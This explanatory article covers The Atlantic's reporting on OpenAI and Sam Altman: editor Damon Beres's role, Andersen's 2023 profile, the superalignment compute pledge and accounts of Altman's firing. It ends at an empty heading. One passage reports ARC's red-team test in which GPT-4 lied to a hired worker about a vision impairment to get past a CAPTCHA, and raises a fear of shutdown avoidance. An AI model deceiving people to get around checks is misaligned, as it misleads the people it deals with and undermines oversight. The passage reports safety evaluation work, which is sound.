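# Damon Beres and The Atlantic's coverage of OpenAI and Sam Altman

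## Who is Damon Beres, and what part did he play in the coverage of OpenAI?

Damon Beres is a journalist and editor who joined The Atlantic in August 2022 as a senior editor for technology. Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced artificial intelligence to a mass public. Over the following year the magazine wrote at length about OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The best-known pieces, both from 2023, were a profile of Altman by Ross Andersen and an account by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of the conflicts behind Altman's brief removal from the job. Beres wrote neither of them. He worked as an editor on the technology desk, and an editor's contribution to an article is usually much harder to establish than a writer's.

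OpenAI's safety culture and its commercial turn recur in the coverage. Safety culture means how far the organisation's habits, staffing and decisions put preventing harm ahead of speed. The commercial turn is OpenAI's move from a nonprofit research laboratory to a company that sells products and answers to investors. Both go back to its unusual corporate structure, and the articles are hard to follow without knowing about it.

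### OpenAI up to November 2023

Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to Andersen's *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?* (2023), they wanted to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work, more safely than a big technology company might. Part of doing this safely is alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. In *The Saga at OpenAI*, Hao told Hendrix (2023) that the founders had chosen an extremely expensive kind of AI and could not raise enough money for it through a nonprofit. So in 2019 they set up a capped-profit subsidiary, which could pay investors a return up to a limit. Andersen reported that the limit for the first investors was 100 times their original stake, and that anything above it would go to education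 or other projects meant to benefit humanity. Microsoft invested $1 billion soon afterwards and reportedly another $12 billion by mid-2023, though OpenAI would not confirm what cap applied to it. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company, but by then more than 99 percent of OpenAI's staff worked in the for-profit arm.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within nine weeks. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief and pressed for Altman's return. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, replaced Murati on 19 November and stayed until 21 November, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. More than 730 of the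 770 staff signed a letter of protest, according to The Week's *OpenAI*. Altman had the job back within days, and Fortune (2023) noted that many questions about the affair were still open.

### A career spent mostly in editing

Beres worked in a series of digital newsrooms before joining The Atlantic in 2022, according to Roush (2022) in *The Atlantic hires Beres as senior editor for tech coverage*. He earned a degree in journalism and sociology at New York University, wrote for the website of NY1, the city's local news channel, and was an associate editor at Reader's Digest. He was then senior tech editor at The Huffington Post (now HuffPost) before moving to Mashable, a news site about technology and online culture, where he became director of editorial programming and later executive editor. He next co-founded OneZero, Medium's technology publication, and served as its editor-in-chief.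 His last job before The Atlantic was editor-in-chief of Unfinished Media, a new brand covering technology and society. He thus went from running small publications to being one of many editors at a large one.

According to Ragan's *Damon Beres*, a biography from his Mashable years, Beres was the site's deputy tech editor and directed its channel on Snapchat Discover, a section of the Snapchat app where publishers post stories. He managed each day's edition from start to finish, choosing the stories and pictures, writing the cover lines, and handling copywriting and editing. He also wrote under his own name about social networks, video games, energy storage and how people cope with a changing world. That suggests a long interest in how technology affects the people who use it, but it isn't good evidence of his views on OpenAI.

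The Atlantic assigned Beres to its science, technology and health desk. Editor & Publisher's *The Atlantic announces hire of Charlie Warzel as staff writer* mentioned him as a recent arrival there, alongside Yasmin Tayag, a new staff writer. The item mainly covered the promotion of Warzel, who had been a contributing writer since November 2021 and would now cover technology full time, including what the magazine described as "tech's most powerful platforms and players". Paul Bisceglio, a deputy editor, announced the appointment to the staff. From late 2022, the technology desk included Beres as an editor and Warzel as a writer, with Bisceglio senior to both.

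### What a senior editor does, and why readers rarely see it

An editor's work at an American magazine usually starts before there is a draft. In commissioning, or assigning, a writer pitches an idea or an editor looks for a writer to take one on, and the two agree on the piece's subject, length and the reporting it needs. When a draft arrives, the editor first works on its structure, which can mean asking for two more interviews, moving a scene from the middle to the top, or cutting a section. The editor then goes through the sentences and claims line by line. Fact-checkers and copy editors review the piece next, and sometimes a lawyer does too. More senior editors may also read it along the way and ask for changes.

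An editor's decisions matter in reporting on a company like OpenAI. An editor can insist that a chief executive's assurance about safety sit next to a critic's reply, or can let it stand alone. An editor also helps decide how far to trust an employee who will not be named. Editors tend to write the headline and the line beneath it, which are all that many readers see. Andersen's profile had different versions of these online and in print. Online, the line under the headline described Altman's "ambitious, ingenious, terrifying quest". In The Atlantic's September 2023 print issue, the piece ran as *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), with the much less admiring line that Altman did not know where AI would lead humanity and was "taking us there anyway". Whoever wrote those lines helped set the tone of the portrait, but is not named at the top of either version.

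By convention, the byline goes to the writer, and even when a magazine publicly praises an editor, it tends not to name specific articles. Roush's 2022 notice credits Beres's team at OneZero with work cited by The New York Times, The Washington Post and others, but names no stories. Four years later, The Atlantic hired another technology editor, Michael Zelenko. *Rest of World exec editor hired by The Atlantic* (Roush, 2026) includes the announcement, which credits him with having "assigned groundbreaking stories", again without titles. Editors are sometimes named in book acknowledgements, award citations and writers' posts of thanks, but these mentions are scattered and depend on someone's generosity.

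### Who edited the two famous pieces?

It is not established whether Beres was involved in either case, but the circumstances make his involvement more likely in one than in the other.

For his magazine profile of Altman, Andersen interviewed him at OpenAI's headquarters in April 2023 and followed him through part of East Asia in June. Beres had been at The Atlantic for about eight months during that reporting, so he could have had a hand in the profile. But the print magazine's own editors may well have handled a long print feature. A few years earlier, the print magazine had an editor, Don Peck, and a deputy editor, Denise Kersten Wills, who were separate from Bisceglio's health, science and technology section. If a similar division held in 2023, the natural first guess is that a print editor handled the profile. Andersen had also been a deputy editor of the magazine himself and did not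 need a technology editor to guide him through the subject. Beres may have read a draft or suggested a source, or he may have had nothing to do with it.

Hao and Warzel's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* appeared on 19 November 2023, two days after the board dismissed Altman. According to Hendrix, it drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. Hao was a contributing writer who had left The Wall Street Journal to work on a book about OpenAI, which helps to explain how the two could report so much over a weekend. Warzel was a staff writer on technology. A senior editor for technology would ordinarily handle a fast piece about a technology company co-written by one of the desk's own writers, so Beres probably had some part in it. But Bisceglio or another editor could have taken the piece that weekend, and with news this large, several people may have worked on it.

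Three days after publication, Hao discussed the reporting in detail with Hendrix. They talked mainly about the company's factions, Microsoft's position and what policymakers should learn, and Hendrix credited the article to Hao and Warzel. People normally discuss journalism this way, so the credit is not evidence for or against Beres's involvement as editor. The best evidence would be a statement from one of the people involved, or a line of thanks in the book Hao was then writing. Until such evidence appears, it is fair to say only that *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* came out of the area of coverage Beres was hired to edit. Andersen's profile is best described as The Atlantic's, with no assumption about Beres.

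### What he wrote himself

On 22 November 2023, the Wednesday after Sam Altman's firing, Beres published "A Chaotic Week at OpenAI" in Atlantic Intelligence, a newsletter series in which the magazine's writers explained AI to general readers. It is the only piece from the crisis with his byline.

The newsletter from that Wednesday shows how the magazine presented the affair while it was still unfolding, but it is unlikely to settle why the board fired Altman. The same day, Hendrix asked Hao whether it was still true that nobody outside knew exactly why. Hao, who had spent the weekend interviewing employees, said this was "100% correct". The sequence of events was clear by then, Hao said, but the board had not been open about its reasons, and it was hard to tell who was leaking to the press. Hao also could not say whether Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led the move against Altman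 or had merely carried the message.

The newsletter shows that Beres was following OpenAI closely the week *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* appeared. This is only slight evidence that he worked on that article too, because newsletter writers often take up subjects their colleagues have reported, whether or not they edited the reporting. His other important signed piece here is an essay on The Atlantic's May 2024 content partnership with OpenAI, which allows OpenAI to use and display the magazine's journalism.

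### His leave, and the work of 2025 and 2026

Beres later took leave from the magazine to write a book, *Easy Mode*, for Scribner. The exact dates of his leave are unconfirmed, as is who ran the technology coverage in his absence. Without those details, it is unclear how much of The Atlantic's AI work, which grew considerably in these years, should be credited to Beres, who was technology editor in 2022.

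Much of that growth involved people other than Beres. In October 2025 the magazine made Alex Reisner, who investigates the data that companies use to train AI models, a staff writer. In the announcement, which appears in Roush (2025), *Reisner named staff writer at The Atlantic*, editor-in-chief Jeffrey Goldberg called Reisner the "mastermind" of AI Watchdog, a project the magazine had just launched. In July 2026 the magazine appointed Zelenko as a senior editor. He had once been executive editor of OneZero, the publication that Beres co-founded. The announcement presents his hire as part of "a major expansion of our coverage of tech and AI" and does not mention Beres, who was on leave to write a book. It gives no support for seeing Zelenko as Beres's replacement, and a growing desk can easily employ two senior editors.

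An Atlantic article on OpenAI from 2025 or 2026 is therefore the work of its named writer and the magazine. Beres gets credit only if his byline or a specific acknowledgement connects him to the article. The same applies to articles from the months when he was certainly working there.

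## What did the 2023 profile of Altman say about safety, and how has it aged?

Ross Andersen's profile of Altman, *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?*, went online in July 2023. After the April interviews at OpenAI's offices, Andersen joined Altman in June for the last part of a world tour, watching him speak in Seoul and interviewing him for nearly an hour in Singapore. He also interviewed Sutskever, Murati and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and spoke to staff who worked on the harm the models could do. They included Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher, and Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, which handles present misuse such as fraud and abuse.

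Much of the article explains how language models learn and what they might do to people's jobs. But it opens on safety, with Altman describing a dangerous AI that OpenAI had built and would never release.

### The safety work Andersen saw

Altman would not discuss what the withheld model did. Andersen treated the behavior as one of the "first inklings of misalignment". Altman's account makes OpenAI look careful, and it may well be true, but readers had only his word for it.

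Andersen had much more information about GPT-4, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Agarwal told him that when training finished, she and her colleagues did not know how powerful it was, and that for all they knew it was ten times more powerful than its predecessor. About 50 outsiders spent months red-teaming it for OpenAI, which means they tried to make it behave badly before its release. GPT-4 gave clear, patient advice on making explosives and choosing targets. It wrote persuasive arguments for persecuting an ethnic group, and it could encourage self-harm in a user who was considering it. The testers could not find every harmful answer, so they worked by category. Willner's example was that a model good enough at chemistry to make one illegal drug did not need a separate test for another. Hundreds of people then rated the model's answers, and OpenAI used the ratings to steer it towards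 safer ones. Andersen wrote that this removed some of the bad behaviour.

OpenAI also approached the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group in Berkeley that tests whether AI systems seek power on their own. Over seven months, a team under Elizabeth Barnes prompted GPT-4 tens of thousands of times. They gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, and let it use websites and run code it had written, as long as it narrated its plans. When a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, blocked the model, it asked a hired worker for help. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model's narration said it should hide what it was, and it claimed to have a vision impairment. Agarwal thought such behaviour could be a precursor to a future model avoiding shutdown. Barnes's team also looked for attempts by the model to copy itself or gather resources by deceiving people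 across the internet, and found none.

This is still the strongest part of the profile. It names people, describes specific procedures, and includes several results that are unflattering to the company. But it leaves out much of what makes up a safety culture. Red-teaming can uncover a fault in a model, but the company's priorities determine whether it then delays a launch or gives scarce computer chips to the people working on the fault, and those priorities are harder for a visitor to see.

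### The pledge of 20 percent

The article gave one figure that bore on OpenAI's priorities. The company had just promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to Sutskever's work on alignment. Sutskever told Andersen that alignment was the hardest technical problem ahead, and conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a powerful AI hold to a chosen set of values. He planned, in part, to build an AI that could help with the research.

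The promise came with a new group, the superalignment team, which was to work on aligning AI more capable than people. *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece by the entrepreneur Shapira from the same month, quoted the team's stated goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. One member preferred to call it the "notkilleveryoneism" team. Shapira's call for a pause shows that the pledge did not reassure everyone, even at the launch. Andersen gave the pledge one sentence and did not explain how OpenAI would count the 20 percent.

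OpenAI never told the team what the 20 percent meant either, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. One of his sources said it could have been 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent under any interpretation. Its share of the company's quarterly budget was much smaller, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

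In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a narrower estimate in a long New Yorker investigation of Altman. People who had worked on or closely with the team told them it got between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power. Tech Brew noted in a summary that this was on the oldest hardware. Some researchers believed the better chips went to work that made money, a claim OpenAI disputes. Farrow and Marantz also reported that when Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

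The two percentages have slightly different bases. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, whereas the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's computing power, which may have grown after that date. Because the team did not last a year, it is hard to defend the 1 or 2 percent on the grounds that it fits a back-loaded promise, with nearly all the computing power arriving in the fourth year. The people who gave these accounts had also been close enough to know what they had requested and not received.

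Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". According to Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities, until they reached a breaking point, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

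Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs and others because they feared losing their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former staff who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company would change it. Anonymity makes the accounts harder to check, and the sources disagreed about timing. Five of them thought the shortage had become worse after Altman's firing and return in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped taking part in the team's work. Another said it went back to the beginning. If the five are right, the worst of the trouble started months after Andersen published, which limits what he could have found out.

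OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm to avoid isolating them. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought this explanation might have some merit, though he granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said they would rely more on rigorous testing of models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. A reasonable case can be made for that approach, since the red-teaming and ARC tests that Andersen described were of this kind and had found real faults. But it departed from what OpenAI had promised in July 2023, when it announced that it had no solution for controlling an AI much smarter than people and needed a fifth of its computing power to look for one.

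### Altman on extinction and regulation

A few weeks before the Singapore conversation, Altman and Sutskever had signed an open letter describing AI as an extinction risk. When Andersen asked what he had in mind, Altman said the danger deserved to be taken seriously whether the chance was 0.5 percent or 50 percent. He had no exact number but said he was "closer to the 0.5 than the 50." He worried most about AI designing pathogens, and described a misaligned model releasing one that spread unnoticed for weeks and then killed half the people it infected. He also worried about AI breaking into nuclear-weapons systems.

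The answer is vaguer than it sounds. By simple distance, anything under about 25 percent is closer to 0.5 than to 50. In multiples, which is how people often think about small risks, the dividing line is 5 percent, ten times 0.5 and a tenth of 50. Either way, nothing short of catastrophe could prove the estimate wrong. It is more useful to ask what Altman thought should follow from it, and whether he stuck to that.

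Altman told Andersen that he saw no "long-term happy path" for humanity without a global body to oversee AI, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. He hoped China would cooperate at least narrowly. He had also told the US Senate that he welcomed regulation. But he argued that Americans would be foolish to slow OpenAI down, because authoritarian governments might get ahead.

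Andersen was sceptical of Altman's welcome for regulation. He noted that such sentiments were easy to express in the United States, where Congress seldom passes a technology law that lobbyists have not diluted. In Europe, where an actual bill would have classed GPT-4 as high-risk, Altman complained of overregulation, and reporters understood him to be threatening to leave the market. Altman said he meant only that OpenAI would not operate in Europe if it could not comply, which Andersen called "perhaps a distinction without a difference". Andersen's scepticism has held up. Farrow and Marantz reported that in 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on safety testing, parts of which resembled what Altman had recommended to the Senate.

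Altman has since changed his position on slowing down. By September 2026 he had backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, for AI companies to slow the development of increasingly powerful models, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Supporting a general slowdown is easier than slowing down alone, so this is not yet evidence of restraint. Within weeks he told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, a remark that Aronoff (2026) took as her starting point in *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* The two statements are compatible, because a person can want the most dangerous work to go more slowly and still think a lot of ordinary damage is worth accepting.

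### "Cokeheads on Wall Street"

Altman was much more definite about money. He told Andersen that he would raise "whatever it takes" for OpenAI to succeed, but that he would not list it on the stock market. He recalled someone advising him never to hand control of a company to "cokeheads on Wall Street".

In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed for a possible initial public offering (IPO). The offering has not happened yet, and reports have given different reasons for the delay. Later that month, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company was considering waiting until 2027 because technology shares were so volatile. A few days later, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation.

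In September, Altman gave Fortune's editor-in-chief a different reason for not going public yet. With everything that was happening on safety, he said, this was "an ill-advised moment to go public", and he ruled out 2026 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The reason was plausible, since public alarm about AI had just risen sharply. But the financial explanations were more than two months older, and OpenAI kept seeking money while it waited. That same month it set out to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors were less keen than it had expected. By 1 December it had cut the targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion and moved the expected listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise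 US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) put the amount raised so far at about $11 billion.

Altman could say that his 2023 remark was about control, which a company can keep while selling shares. But Andersen reported it as something Altman would not do, and OpenAI has been preparing to do it since June 2026. The other half of the remark, about raising whatever it takes, was accurate.

### A tool or an agent

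When Andersen raised the ARC experiments, Altman stressed that GPT-4 was much more like a tool than a creature. It could look through an email thread or help with a reservation, but it was not an autonomous agent that makes its own decisions to pursue a goal over a long period.

This was a fair description of GPT-4, but it didn't reassure for long because it concerned one model and not the direction of the company. Altman said in the same conversation that it might be prudent to try building an AI with true agency soon, before the technology became too powerful, so that people could "get more comfortable with it". Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had taught Sutskever, agreed that researchers should run experiments on how such systems try to escape control. Andersen found the idea chilling. He also saw that Altman's plans would eventually require building far more autonomous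 systems.

OpenAI now sells AI agents. Farrow and Marantz described a $50 billion deal, announced early in 2026, that made Amazon the exclusive reseller of OpenAI's platform for business agents. In 2023 Altman had presented agency as a precaution, something to study while the stakes were low. Selling agents is different from what Hinton was asking for. It may also teach a company how agents behave, but customers buy them to get work done, and will pay more for agents that can do more of it unsupervised.

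### Andersen's verdict, and whether profiles like this are a distraction

Near the end of the profile, Andersen called Altman extremely intelligent, more thoughtful about the future than many of his peers, and apparently "sincere in his intention to invent something for the greater good". He added that if Altman's team were not racing to build AGI, others would be, some perhaps with worse values. Regardless, he concluded that no person, company or group of companies in one Californian valley should steer the kind of forces Altman imagined. He wrote that a founding charter that had "already proved flexible" would not protect the public, and that doing so would take "a vigorous new politics". Altman said he welcomed guidance from the state, but Andersen wrote that in a democracy "we don't need his permission".

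This was a good way to build the argument. Later accusations about Altman's honesty, many of which The New Yorker collected in 2026, weaken the judgement that he was sincere, but they don't affect the conclusion, because Andersen had argued that even the best intentions would not be enough.

He also thought that the public had not quite grasped what was happening, and for a long time he was right. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) wrote that the mainstream had largely dismissed the risk of extinction as fantasy until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, but that doesn't affect the view count. Public attention came three years after the profile, and a warning from inside the industry did more to attract it than magazine journalism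 had.

The subtitle of Aronoff's essay, which The New Republic also ran as *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argued that it suits technology executives if the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. Karen Hao, who had co-written The Atlantic's account of the firing, made a related complaint in The Guardian in May 2026, during the court case between Musk and Altman. *The Elon Musk v Sam Altman battle is a distraction* argued that fixating on which man was less trustworthy drew attention from a deeper problem. According to a summary of the article, Hao saw that problem as the race to build ever larger systems, which takes money and talent away from safety and other kinds of AI research.

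Some of this applies to Andersen. He described Altman's large blue eyes, his collection of books about technological revolutions, and his old plan to sit out a disaster in Big Sur with guns, gold and gas masks. But he also discussed the European bill, licences for the largest clusters of chips, compulsory reporting of incidents and an off switch for highly capable AI, and he ended with a demand for democratic control. It is hard to say that this diverted attention from regulation. A stronger objection is that OpenAI's own people supplied much of the discussion of how to govern OpenAI. Altman suggested the world agency, Agarwal suggested the licences and the incident reports, and Andersen quoted no legislator or regulator on what a law should contain.

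Aronoff's subtitle leaves out one reason to care about an executive's character. No law required OpenAI to keep its 20 percent pledge, so whether the superalignment team got its chips depended on whether a handful of managers kept their word. Admittedly, this is also an argument for having such a law.

Andersen's access got him material an outsider could not have had. Agarwal and Willner spoke frankly about how badly GPT-4 behaved before its final training, Sutskever admitted that he did not know how to solve the problem he was working on, and Altman made several on-the-record statements that he can now be held to. But nearly everyone who described OpenAI's safety work to Andersen either worked there or, like Barnes, had tested the model at the company's request. His outside sceptics, such as Yann LeCun of Meta and the linguist Emily Bender, doubted how much language models understood, which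 is a separate matter from how OpenAI was run. Musk came closest to being a dissenting insider, but he had left the board years before. He had compared the for-profit arm to a rainforest charity turning into a lumber company. According to Farrow and Marantz, Leike e-mailed board members after GPT-4's release to say that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first, with alignment and safety third. No current or former employee says anything similar in Andersen's article.

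## What did Hao and Warzel report about Altman's firing, and did later evidence bear it out?

Insiders with complaints like Leike's did talk to The Atlantic four months later. Hao and Warzel (2023) spoke to ten current and former employees for *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, which the magazine published on 19 November and updated the next day, while Altman was still out of the job. The article presented the firing as the end of a power struggle between one group that wanted to release AI products quickly and expected good to come of it, and another that feared advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. They had worked together for years, until the success of ChatGPT, which "broke OpenAI in half" according to the blurb for the audio version, gave the first group customers, revenue and a reason to hurry.

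Hao and Warzel put Altman and Brockman on the commercial side and reported that Sutskever had grown more worried about whether OpenAI was upholding the nonprofit's mission. The day after the article came out, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that it "strongly supports the theory" that the firing resulted from disagreements over commercial speed and safety. That was a fair reading, though most of the article's evidence was about the company and very little was about the board.

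### Inside the company after ChatGPT

In the autumn of 2022 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 when its leaders heard that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, was working on a chatbot. According to Hao and Warzel, the leaders told employees to release one within weeks by adding a chat window to the existing GPT-3.5 model. Managers called it a "low-key research preview". In a passage that Willison quoted, Hao and Warzel wrote that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise the launch had happened. Some who did know bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman tweeted that it had reached a million users within five days.

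The story of the bet, which comes from one employee, makes OpenAI look badly unprepared. But it also counts against the harshest reading of the launch, that the company knowingly traded safety for a hit product, since staff reportedly expected 100,000 users at most. Commercial pressure grew after the launch, once the company saw how popular the product was.

The trust and safety staff felt that pressure early. Users opened accounts in bulk to collect the free credit that came with each one, and OpenAI moved people from an already small team off other kinds of abuse to deal with the fraud. Some employees struggled with their mental health. Others learned that OpenAI had fired a colleague only when they noticed the person had disappeared from Slack, the company's messaging app. The fraud cost OpenAI money, but the extra accounts also helped abusive users get around bans, so fighting it served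 safety as well as revenue. Any company growing this fast with so few people on the job would have had trouble, which makes the episode better evidence of an understaffed safety operation than of an ideological split.

The split shows more clearly in the reaction to GPT-4. Many members of the alignment team were uneasy about how quickly OpenAI had launched the model and built it into other products, and they believed they had not done enough safety work on it. Andersen had described months of red-teaming on the same model. Both accounts can be true, since months of testing can still leave a safety team unsatisfied. Leike's e-mail to the board, which came to light in 2026, strongly supports Hao and Warzel on this point because he wrote it at the time, before there was a firing to explain.

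Sutskever led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" and commissioned a wooden effigy of an AI that worked against human interests, which he set on fire. Hao later added that Sutskever told new researchers in the summer of 2023 that OpenAI would build a bunker before releasing AGI. One researcher told her that Sutskever was among a group who believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture", a remark that Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) repeated in Fortune. These details establish that Sutskever's beliefs were sincere and intense, but they are a poor guide to what he showed the other directors that autumn, which was a collection of screenshots about how Altman managed people.

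Hao and Warzel could not have known about the screenshots. Their sources worked at OpenAI and could describe the company, but the board had not told the staff why it fired Altman.

### The explanation the board gave

The directors had said publicly only that Altman was not consistently candid with them. Shear, the second interim chief executive, then wrote on X that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety and that their reasoning was completely different. He said he had checked this before taking the job, and that he would not have taken it without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Shear had reason to reassure people, since most of his new staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft. Still, his statement was the most direct evidence available that week, and it fits poorly with an article that blamed a fight over safety and commerce. But he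 denied only a "specific" disagreement, and a board can lose confidence in someone over many small matters, several of which involve safety.

Helen Toner, an AI-policy expert who was one of the four directors behind the firing, described it in roughly those terms in May 2024. She told a podcast that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. In the end, as Fortune (2024) quoted her, "all four of us who fired him" decided they could not believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Toner's examples varied in strength:

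- The board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Hao and Warzel's own reporting helps Altman here. The underlying model had been available to developers since March 2022, and if nobody in the betting pool guessed above 100,000, he could plausibly have thought the launch too minor to report.
- Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
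- On several occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. This is the most serious of her examples, because the directors could not judge how well those processes worked if the descriptions were wrong.
- After Toner co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, Altman lied to other directors in an effort to push her out. She said they were already discussing his removal by then.

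In March 2024, after a review by the law firm WilmerHale, OpenAI attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and said that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. If that is right, it seriously undermines the 2023 article. But the finding is hard to check. Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the firm never wrote a report and gave its findings orally to two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that it seemed designed to limit transparency. Taylor called the inquiry thorough and independent.

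Altman's allies found a cruder version of the ideological explanation useful. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist who helped Altman that weekend, has insisted that effective altruists staged a coup. Effective altruism is a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about AI. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called a similar claim, that such people set out to destroy OpenAI, "paranoid and false". Hao and Warzel did not allege a coup, but readers who think of a company as two camps of believers can easily dismiss a complaint about someone's honesty as a product of the complainer's beliefs.

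### Hao's second account

In May 2025 The Atlantic published another article by Hao, *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*, adapted from her book *Empire of AI*. OpenAI and Altman had refused to cooperate with the book, so the account lacks any defence they might have offered. But Hao had interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, compared with ten people for the 2023 article.

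The second article, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes at length, put far more weight on Altman's conduct. Hao reported that shortly before the firing, Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". The board had also found that he had not been forthcoming about a range of matters, including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's rules. That body, run jointly with Microsoft, reviewed models before release. Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI".

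By then Sutskever was spending half his time on safety, which fits the 2023 account. But he thought Altman's behaviour was both eroding any chance of sound decisions about safety and slowing down research. Someone who simply wanted OpenAI to go slower would hardly have minded the delays to research. The Washington Post had similarly reported, in an article listed in Gwern's bibliography on the affair, that senior employees had complained that Altman was psychologically abusive and created delays, and that their complaints were a major factor in the board's decision.

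Hao still wrote that the firing might have taken OpenAI away from "aggressive commercialization and Altman". She blamed the firing's failure partly on the board's unclear reasons and partly on employees' fear of losing a chance to sell valuable shares. According to Fortune (2025), the public explanation for the firing changed over the same period. At first it centred on Altman's leadership and communication with the board, particularly about safety. Later reports revealed that executives including Murati and Sutskever had questioned whether he was suited to the job.

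Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, who was writing her own book about Altman, reached a compatible conclusion. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises her account, in which the directors came to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he should go. Hagey and Hao were writing about a small group of people, so they may share sources, and their accounts shouldn't be treated as entirely independent.

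### The memos and the safety reviews

Farrow and Marantz obtained the memos Sutskever sent to his fellow directors in the autumn of 2023. The reporters described about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents with explanatory text. One memo began with a list of Altman's alleged patterns of behaviour, and the first item was "Lying". The reporters found no single act that explained the firing. The alleged deceptions included offering two people the same job and giving contradictory accounts of who would appear on a live stream.

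They reported episodes that bore directly on safety. In December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let users adapt the model to particular tasks and one that deployed it as a personal assistant. As Tasha McCauley, another director, left that meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required review, and Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing.

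The third episode came in 2023, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-4 Turbo. Altman apparently told Murati that the model did not need safety approval, and cited Jason Kwon, the general counsel. Murati asked Kwon, who replied on Slack that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told the reporters that the matter was "not a big deal".

Altman did not accept the general charge. He attributed the criticism to having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career, and said he had changed his commitments in good faith to adapt to a fast-moving field. When the board pressed him after the firing to admit a pattern of deception, he said he could not change his personality, according to people on the call. Altman told The New Yorker he did not recall the exchange, and suggested he might have meant that he tried to be a unifying force. These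 answers suggest a different motive for his behaviour, but they do not explain why he gave directors wrong information about safety approvals.

### What the witnesses said under oath

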